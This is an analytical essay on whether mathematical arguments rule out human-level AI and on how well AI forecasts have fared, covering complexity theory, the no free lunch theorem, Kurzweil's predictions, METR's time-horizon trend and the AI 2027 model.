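James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, surveyed AI for Britain's Science Research Council in a 1973 report. He blamed much of the field's disappointing progress on the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of ways to combine the items in a program's store of knowledge grows far faster than the store itself. He thought programs could do well in narrow areas where people supplied a lot of expert knowledge, but was pessimistic about general-purpose programs. British funding for AI fell sharply afterwards.

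A problem with 100 yes-or-no choices has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need some 40 trillion years to try them all. To prove that every program faces this limit, one has to show that no faster method exists.

Computer scientists had just begun to study that question. Stephen Cook in 1971 and Richard Karp in 1972 examined problems whose solutions are easy to check but seem hard to find. In 3-SAT, a standard example, the task is to decide whether a list of conditions can all be satisfied at once, where each condition offers three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial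 time. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP. Most experts believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

If P ≠ NP, no method solves every 3-SAT problem in polynomial time, but particular problems may still be easy. For instance, a fast method always works if each condition has only two alternatives. Modern solvers use "conflict-driven clause learning". When a series of choices leads to a contradiction, the program works out which choices caused it and adds a condition that rules out that combination. Engineers routinely use such solvers on problems with hundreds of thousands of variables, where trying every combination would be hopeless. Lighthill was describing a real difficulty with the programs of 1973, but the exponential number of combinations did not show that it would last.

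### Why "no free lunch" rules out so little

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and William Macready proved the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that every learning method does equally well on cases it has not seen, averaged over all possible rules for assigning answers to inputs. For example, three yes-or-no inputs have eight possible combinations, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules that assign a "yes" or "no" to each combination. If a learner has seen the correct answers for six combinations, four rules still fit. For each unseen combination, two of those rules give "yes" and two give "no", so any prediction is right half the time on average.

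Some critics infer from the theorem that a general-purpose learning machine is impossible. This inference requires treating every rule as equally likely to occur in the world. Twenty yes-or-no inputs can be combined in about a million ways, which allows about 2 to the power of a million rules. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ of these can be written as programs of 1,000 binary digits or fewer, so nearly all the rules in the average are patternless lists of answers. People are no better than machines at predicting such lists, so if the theorem ruled out general intelligence in machines, it would also rule it out in humans.

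Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that every practical learning method has an "inductive bias", a built-in tendency to prefer some rules over others. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet had a bias that suits natural images. Whether some bias suits human language or reasoning depends on what language and reasoning are like, so a critic needs evidence about this world rather than an average over all conceivable worlds. The theorem does rule out a method that assumes nothing and is best at everything, but no forecast of machine intelligence depends on such a method existing.

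### A proof that learning from people is intractable

Iris van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, went further than earlier sceptics by putting the forecast itself into mathematical form. They imagined an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. The engineer wants a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

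Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation described in n binary digits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those a person might show in that situation. If people might do 10 out of 1,000 possible things, a program that acts at random will look human 1 per cent of the time, and A has to do better by a margin ε(n). The margin can shrink as n grows, though not exponentially fast. The learning method is also allowed to fail often. Van Rooij and colleagues set the bar very low so that their result would apply to any more ambitious project.

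Their proof uses the problem of distinguishing data that a short, fast program predicts perfectly from data that no program of that length predicts noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara had proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that this problem is at least as hard as any in NP. But a fast learning method would make it easy, because one could run the method on the data several times and test whether any of the resulting programs beat chance on fresh samples. So no such method exists unless fast programs that use random choices can solve every problem in NP.

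From this, van Rooij and colleagues forecast that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They called such systems "decoys" and argued that anyone who finds such a system very human-like has not tested it critically enough.

Guerzhoy found a gap between the proof and the forecast. The engineer is supposed to learn from data about human behaviour, but the proof requires the method to work on data from any source a computer can quickly sample. Human behaviour is much more regular than arbitrary data of this kind. A person's chess moves, for example, nearly always follow the rules. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew, but leaves open whether a fast method can learn to act like people.

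He also showed that the argument would rule out tasks that programs can learn. Its steps stay the same if "human behaviour" is replaced with "labels for ImageNet photographs", yet networks have learned to label those photographs. The argument would also imply that no program can learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

Hirahara's paper contains another reason for doubt. In the hard cases, the standard method of Gaussian elimination easily finds a rule that fits the data. The hard part is deciding whether a much shorter program would also fit. The difficulty therefore depends on the limit K. An engineer who met such a case could use a longer program, and Van Rooij and colleagues themselves allow the engineer to buy more memory.

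Someone might try to repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that really is unlearnable. Guerzhoy considers the possibility that people can carry out any procedure, including ones whose results are practically impossible to learn from examples. But people have limited working memory, so they write down intermediate steps, and a machine that sees those steps can learn the procedure more easily. A person using a secret code would be unpredictable to anyone without the key, but that hardly shows that machines can't be intelligent. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human-like AI unlearnable, not that he has proved it learnable.

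Guerzhoy's 2026 paper adds an argument from evolution. If no physical process can produce human-level language without an astronomical amount of work, then its appearance on Earth was an exponentially unlikely accident. He thinks it would be more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP than to accept this. The argument is strong against the claim that minds with human-level language are intractable to produce by any means, but weaker against van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution did not work by copying recorded human behaviour.

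That difference also limits what van Rooij and colleagues' theorem could show, even with a sound proof. Good's ultraintelligent machine has to outperform people, not imitate them, and a program can prove theorems without making a human mathematician's mistakes. Van Rooij and colleagues have a stronger argument when they object to calling human-level AI inevitable merely because thought is a kind of computation. They quote Simon's 1957 claim about machines that think as an early example. The Dartmouth proposal likewise assumed that because machine intelligence was possible in principle, it could be achieved soon.

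### The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many hardness results need a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. The strong version (SETH) is roughly the conjecture that for versions of the problem with longer clauses, no algorithm does much better than trying every combination of values.

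On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted ETH, and Anthropic released its own proof soon afterwards. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the new running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. Apart from a polynomial factor, it is

2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

The fraction log log n / √(log n) approaches zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any constant c > 0. This contradicts ETH, and SETH is also false because it implies ETH. A computer has checked a proof of a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute both.

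The fraction shrinks extremely slowly. If logarithms are taken to base 2 and the constant hidden in the O is ignored, it does not fall to one half until n is 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. Stefan Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version of the algorithm that achieves this bound tries every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The refutation changed what theorists can prove, but it did not make any real 3-SAT problem easier, and Fortnow expects that the method will never beat conflict-driven clause learning in practice.

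Theorems of the form "if ETH is true, this problem is hard" remain valid, but ETH is false, so they no longer give any reason to think the problem is hard. One example is the problem of finding k people in a network of n who all know one another. Trying every group takes roughly nᵏ steps, and ETH implied that no method could do fundamentally better. Someone may still prove the same limit another way.

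The evidence for such assumptions had always been heuristic. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a draft from about two years earlier that lists reasons for believing P ≠ NP. Many people have tried and failed to find a fast method for any NP-complete problem, a fast method for one would solve them all, and the writer simply thinks that none exists. The draft acknowledges that the failed attempts are not mathematical evidence. These attempts resemble Dreyfus's evidence about chess programs, except that far more people had tried for far longer.

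Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that nobody could be completely confident in two stronger assumptions, SETH and the unique games conjecture, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. Ten years later AI had refuted SETH and proved the unique games conjecture. The refutation removed the support for the argument that computers cannot measure the difference between two texts much faster than the standard method. The unique games conjecture implies a limit on how well fast methods can approximate "vertex cover", the smallest set of points that touches every link in a network, and that limit now depends only on P ≠ NP.

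None of the theorems that sceptics used against machine intelligence depended on ETH.

| Result | Unproved assumption about hardness |
|---|---|
| Gödel's and Turing's theorems | None |
| The theorems in *Perceptrons* | None |
| Lighthill's count of combinations | None for trying every combination. A limit on all methods needs at least P ≠ NP |
| "No free lunch" | None, but it averages over all possible rules |
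| Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem | Fast programs that use random choices cannot solve every problem in NP, which implies P ≠ NP |
| The limits on finding groups in a network | ETH, now refuted |

P versus NP remains open. ETH implies P ≠ NP, but the reverse does not hold, so refuting ETH does not refute P ≠ NP. The new method for 3-SAT is still far slower than polynomial time, and it does not affect results that need only P ≠ NP.

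The refutation does draw attention to a loose step in van Rooij and colleagues' forecast that learning to act like people in realistic situations would take an "astronomical" amount of resources. Their theorem rules out polynomial time, but some running times that grow faster than any polynomial are still practical. For example, a method that takes n^(log log n) steps, with logarithms to base 2, needs about nine billion steps at n = 1,000, which an ordinary computer can do in a few seconds. To get from "not polynomial" to "astronomical", they need a further assumption about how fast the running time grows. ETH was the best-known such assumption. A weaker one could replace it, but they would have to state it.

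Mathematical proof is a good test of whether worst-case results set practical limits. Deciding whether a statement has a formal proof of a given length is NP-complete, so if P ≠ NP, no fast method can do it for every statement. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems in October 2026, although its AI had solved fewer than a tenth of the problems it was given. In 2022 Fortnow thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that he failed to imagine AI finding proofs itself within five years. He has given up predicting what AI will prove next, though he still believes that P versus NP needs new techniques that AI will not find on its own.

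## How the forecasts turned out, and whether formal models did better

Fortnow expected too little of AI, and Simon expected too much of chess programs. Single cases like these can't show how well people forecast AI in general. That requires collecting many forecasts and scoring them by the same rules.

### Predictions from 1950 to 2012

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute searched the online literature and collected 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed the 95 that gave a date.

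The predicted dates varied widely. Armstrong and colleagues, who summarized the results two years later, report a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. These figures exclude predictions beyond 2100, so the full spread was larger. The predictions did not appear to converge over time, and those that had failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet arrived.

More than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years after they were made. If forecasters had seen AI getting closer, those writing in 1990 should have expected a shorter wait than those writing in 1970. Armstrong and colleagues looked for signs that people tend to predict AI just in time to save them from death, and found none. Forecasters may choose dates about twenty years away because that is soon enough to interest readers but too distant for many of them to check the prediction.

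The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column about how each person arrived at the prediction. They counted the 62 entries marked "expert authority" as predictions by experts, although the label seems to have meant that the forecaster relied on expert intuition without giving further reasons. They counted the other 33 as predictions by non-experts, so Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each had predictions in both groups.

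Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the forecaster's field. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

| Forecasters | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but they appear to differ. That doesn't show that AGI researchers knew more, because people who think AGI is close are more likely to work on it. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title as Grace's, accepted the correction but argued that experts still looked like poor forecasters of AI because they disagreed widely with one another and many of their predictions had already failed.

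The database also contains only what people chose to publish. In 1973 the AI researcher Donald Michie published a survey of about ten times as many people as made the other known predictions from before 1980. It suggests that most computer scientists of the time did not expect human-level AI by 2014. The database seems to count the survey as one prediction. The famous early forecasts were too optimistic, but they may be poor evidence of what most of the field believed.

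### Forecasting without feedback

Psychologists have found that the quality of expert judgement depends mainly on the task. Armstrong and colleagues use a list by James Shanteau, in which experts do well when the task repeats, the thing they are judging stays the same, they can split the problem into parts, and they soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred such forecasts can check whether it rained on about 70 per cent of those days. Someone who predicts that AI will arrive in twenty years may see only two such predictions tested in a career.

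AI forecasting meets almost none of Shanteau's conditions. The only clear advantage Armstrong and colleagues found is that people expect such forecasts to contain errors.

It is also hard to pick the right expert. The Dartmouth proposers included the designer of IBM's first mass-produced computer, and their plan split the problem into sensible parts. Dreyfus had no training in the field. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a careful reader would have trusted the Dartmouth group over Dreyfus, and would have been wrong to do so for the next few decades. For claims by people outside the field, they suggest imagining that someone else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury, had written the same words, and checking whether the claims still seem convincing.

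More practically, they suggest asking experts to design a simple model and then use it to make the forecast, instead of asking them for a date. In other fields, this has often worked better than the same experts' unaided judgement.

### Scoring Kurzweil

Kurzweil's forecasts can be tested unusually thoroughly because *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. Armstrong and colleagues split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements. Nine volunteers, each working in a different random order, made 531 assessments. According to *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*, the organizers recruited the volunteers on LessWrong and a Reddit forum about futurology, so the volunteers were probably not hostile to this kind of forecast. A prediction for 2009 also counted as true if it had come true by 2011.

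For 2019 there were 105 statements, and 34 volunteers made 3,078 assessments. Slashdot gives the results.

| Verdict | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Could not decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

On this count, about 42 per cent of the assessments for 2009 were favourable, compared with 24 per cent for 2019. Reviewing his own predictions for 2009, Kurzweil credited himself with 102 out of 108 in one count and 127 out of 147 in another.

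Some of this gap comes from vague wording. A charitable reader will accept a vague prediction that a stricter reader rejects, as a commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil: the results* pointed out. One reader who required every part of a prediction to be right put Kurzweil's success rate at 10 to 20 per cent. But vagueness can't easily explain a score of 94 per cent, and Armstrong and colleagues suspect that he did not make good use of feedback. They advise paying more attention to his model, in which computing improves exponentially, than to his judgement.

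The percentage of correct predictions is a poor measure of skill. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told volunteers to ignore how trivial a statement was, so "people will breathe oxygen" would have counted as true. The best-rated prediction for 2019 was that the human underclass would still be an issue. Armstrong and colleagues thought 42 per cent correct was impressive for the 2009 predictions because many of them were quite specific, but they admit that this is subjective.

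The failures are more informative. The volunteers unanimously judged five of the 2019 predictions false, including one that phone calls would routinely project three-dimensional images into people's eyes. Kurzweil also expected most meetings and teaching to take place remotely. This wasn't true in 2019 but seems to have become true in 2020 because of the pandemic. The technology had been good enough for years, but most people had preferred to meet in person. A trend in computing power is much more useful for predicting what people will be able to do than what they will want.

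Some of Kurzweil's defenders say he is right but about ten years early. By his own standard, that would be a serious fault. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that he says in his talks that he began studying rates of change because technology businesses often build what they intended but get the timing wrong.

### Hard work, insight and the Riemann hypothesis

Timing is easier to predict when a goal needs only sustained work, not new insight. Armstrong and colleagues noted that managers are often quite good at estimating how long a project will take, as long as they are not directly involved in it. Moore's law is an extreme case, in which the efforts of many engineers average out to fairly steady growth. Scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer was one of the few plans for AI that Armstrong and colleagues thought could succeed through sustained work.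 If AI instead needed several insights as hard as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, they argued, any forecast of its date should have a much wider margin of error.

The Riemann hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the seven, or substantially help to, by 2040. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of this kind. Todd himself had put the chance at 7 per cent by the end of 2027. By his count, AI solved its first Millennium problem in September 2026,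 two months before the Riemann proof.

Todd had noticed that AI was getting better at hard problems with known answers, but he expected a larger gap than there turned out to be between solving those and having original ideas. He underestimated how far a measured ability would carry over to an unmeasured one, and extending the measured trend more carefully would not have corrected that mistake.

AI has also made some insights more like grind, in that their total number is roughly predictable. OpenAI's success rate in October 2026 was a little under one open problem in ten. If that rate held for similar problems, a company that set its AI to work on several thousand more could expect to solve a few hundred, but it wouldn't know which ones, and the date of any particular proof would be as uncertain as before. A forecast of machine intelligence therefore depends partly on whether progress needs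 one specific idea or any one of many.

### Whether complicated models forecast better

In 2015 the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong (a different Armstrong) reviewed 32 papers containing 97 comparisons between simple and complex forecasting methods. They called a method simple if the people who had to act on its forecasts could easily understand it. None of the papers showed, on balance, that complexity made forecasts more accurate. In the 25 papers that gave figures, complexity increased the error by 27 per cent on average.

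A model with more parameters can fit past data more closely, but some of what it fits is chance variation. Each extra parameter also needs a value, and when there are no data to estimate it from, somebody has to guess.

Comparisons like these require known outcomes, so they are most informative about things that people forecast often. There is no set of past arrivals of human-level AI on which to test methods. The review is also not evidence against formal methods in general, since a one-line formula is just as formal as a large simulation. Two AI forecasts from spring 2025 allow a comparison between a simple formal method, METR's trend line, and a complicated one, the AI 2027 simulation.

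### METR's trend in task length

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, measured how long a task AI can finish. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person anywhere from one second to 30 hours, and timed people on most of them. They then had 12 leading models, released between 2019 and 2025, try each task about eight times. For each model they fitted the curve

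chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time the task takes a person and b measures how quickly the model's success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50 per cent "time horizon". GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Horizons doubled about every 207 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

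A month of full-time work is 167 hours, about 91 times o3's horizon, so reaching it requires six and a half more doublings. If horizons keep doubling every 207 days, that will take 3.7 years, until near the end of 2028. Kwa and colleagues gave a range from mid-2028 to mid-2031. If all the measured horizons were ten times too long, the date would be less than two years later. The date is more sensitive to the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues noted that progress might have sped up since 2024, and if horizons doubled every four months, AI would reach month-long tasks in mid-2027.

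Later checks suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used stronger people to time the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reports that, overall, human time is a good guide to how hard a task is for AI, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. A doubling in that range may not mean the same as a doubling elsewhere.

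"Human time" also depends on who is being timed. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on their own organization's code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The models did as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A model with a two-hour horizon can therefore be doing work that takes a maintainer a few minutes.

The trend can forecast AI performance on real work only if success on METR's tasks carries over to that work. The original tasks all had automatic scoring, which many jobs lack. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, added longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement. One task was to design new tests of AI, and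 METR's staff considered none of the models' tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their own research work. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would be about five doublings, or a delay of 20 months if horizons double every four months. But Naam found that the gap was widening. If that continues, horizons on real work are growing more slowly than METR's trend, and shifting METR's line by a fixed number of months will not correct the forecast.

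### AI 2027

In April 2025, a small group called the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. AI 2027 presents that date as plausible, though none of its authors considered it the median. Several appendices and a computer simulation support the scenario. Like Cotra's biological anchors, the simulation combines many estimates, each with a range.

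One of its two methods starts from METR's data. Each forecaster chooses the time horizon an AI would need to be a "superhuman coder", which does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. A simulation extends the trend in METR's data to that horizon, adds some months for costs to fall, and then shortens the wait to account for AI helping with the research. It repeats this many times with different values.

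The forecasters gave about 40 per cent probability to ordinary exponential growth and about 40 per cent to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal worked out what this faster curve implies in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together take

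4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The starting horizon does not appear in the sum. Someone who changed it in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds found that the simulation's single most likely date was still in 2026.

All the curves in this table start from an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes, as the simulation did.

| Months after the start | Doubling every 207 days | Doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
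|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 51 minutes | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 2.9 hours | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 9.8 hours | 64 hours | 5 working years |
| 44 | 22 hours | 220 hours | 9 million working years |

The simulation doesn't use the curve that far, because it changes method once the horizon reaches the forecaster's threshold. But the curve still affects dates before that point. Eli Lifland set the threshold for a superhuman coder at 10 years of work, and Nikola Jurkovic set it at a month and a half. With steady doublings every 4.5 months, their dates would be 28 months apart. On the faster curve they are less than eight months apart, so the choice of curve makes a large disagreement look minor.

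The 10 per cent figure had little support. The first version of the simulation treated it as certain, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. The authors argued that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks takes less extra skill than going from one day to two, but had not measured this. They also pointed to faster progress since 2024, but that is equally consistent with a single change to a faster steady rate. Another of their arguments, about companies releasing models sooner after training, counted against their conclusion if it was valid at all, and Lifland agreed to remove it.

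One of the authors answered that the model was still the "least bad" one, and that publishing it allowed people like titotal to find its faults. *The practical value of flawed models* also defends using such models, though its author had put the probability of the faster curve at about zero when experimenting with the code. People have to make plans before anyone has a good model, and titotal could criticize the 10 per cent figure only because it was in the code. But the least bad model can still be too weak to base a career or a policy on, which was titotal's main worry.

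In spring 2026, about a year after AI 2027 appeared, METR measured an 80 per cent horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. That is longer than any of the curves in the table gives for 12 months, and far longer than METR's original trend gives. But METR had revised its set of tasks in the meantime. Moving the curves' starting point back by two to four months would also put the result on either of the faster curves, so one year of data cannot show which of them is right.

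### How the authors revised their forecasts

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75 per cent in July, after more data came in. The scenario was therefore too fast by their own grading, whereas METR's original trend had been too slow.

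The forecasters also kept changing their dates. By April Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons for the change, including new data from METR. But Kokotajlo had also used his own expert judgement to change a number in the model, cutting the time horizon he thought such a coder would need from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

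In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". They did not know what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Titotal had objected to the shape of the curve, and they now acknowledged that disagreement about the shape could lead to vastly different predictions. They added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on revenue.

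In November METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that, if this is right, AI's speedup of research is five months ahead of the schedule in AI 2027. They now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

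This new forecast depends heavily on one uncertain measurement. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It also had no decisive evidence that AI was the cause, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The forecasters deserve credit for revising in public and grading themselves, which gives them feedback that earlier forecasters lacked. But their dates move by a year or more within a few months, so they are not precise enough to plan around.

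### The underestimates of 2025 and 2026

In October 2026, Todd scored forecasts covering the previous 18 months and found that almost everyone had expected AI to progress too slowly. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political events, made the largest errors. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) had found the same pattern in an earlier tournament, which included a question about a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

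| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Achieved in July 2025 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

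Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still too low. He gives two reasons. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed a rate halfway between the old and new ones in case the change did not last. He also measured gains in test scores in percentage points when he should have measured them proportionally. A rise from 2 to 4 per cent is a doubling, and the equivalent rise from 10 per cent is to 20, not 12.

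Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. He may have been too optimistic about revenue, since his median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion by the end of 2026.

These misses are correlated, because the same acceleration affected all the tests and anyone who failed to foresee it would be wrong about several at once. Todd's evidence for underestimation is still strong, but it covers one unusual period.

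A different sample gives the opposite result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of what it calls the loudest public predictions. It had settled five by September 2026, and four of those had failed because their dates passed before the predicted event happened, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five hand-picked predictions are weak evidence, but people who volunteer a bold date are a different group from people who answer a survey, and Simon differed from the computer scientists in Michie's survey in the same way.

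The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel again in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree that it exists before 2100. If so, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Because these dates are conditional, the experts' figures imply only about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 per cent), and even odds in the late 2050s.

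The panel also forecast METR's 80 per cent time horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and before the survey closed, METR announced that Mythos had reached 3.1 hours. The median forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, as in METR's original paper. The more recent rate of doubling every four months would have given a forecast of about 6.4 hours. Todd had predicted six hours, and in October he thought that forecast was on track.

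The experts' longer forecast is harder to reconcile with either rate. Their median forecast was an 8-hour horizon by 2030, although even a seven-month doubling time would bring it in autumn 2027. They may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, or doubted that METR could go on measuring such long tasks. But a one-line formula with a recent, measured rate seems to have done better than expert judgement here, at least over the first few months. The more elaborate model of AI 2027 also did well on some measures, and Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts, but nothing in its record so far shows that the extra complexity helped.

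### Early overestimates and recent underestimates

The early AI forecasts that people remember come mostly from enthusiasts who published them, while many recent ones come from surveys, so comparing the two is weak evidence that forecasters have gone from too optimistic to too pessimistic. The closest modern counterparts to Simon and Newell are the leaders of AI companies, whom Todd found slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected in six months usually took between six and 18. Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would become chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. Both groups could be out by a factor of three or four, which meant a delay of a year for the company leaders' forecasts and thirty years for Simon and Newell's.

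The subjects of the forecasts have also changed. Turing and Good forecast abilities that no machine had, while most of the recent forecasts that have been scored concern tests that AI systems were already taking. A forecaster in 2025 could look up the previous year's results and see how fast they were changing, whereas Simon had a few programs and no measure of their progress.

The panel's date of around 2050 is more like Good's forecast, and nobody can score it yet. Recent surprises suggest that the date may be too late, and the panel members have moved a little in that direction. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will have changed society by 2040, the average expert's forecast rose by 0.2 points in nine months and the average superforecaster's by 0.39. But AI could keep beating forecasts on tests with clear answers and still take decades to match professionals at work that needs judgement.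 Treating the test results as proof that AI will soon match them would be Bar-Hillel's first-step fallacy.
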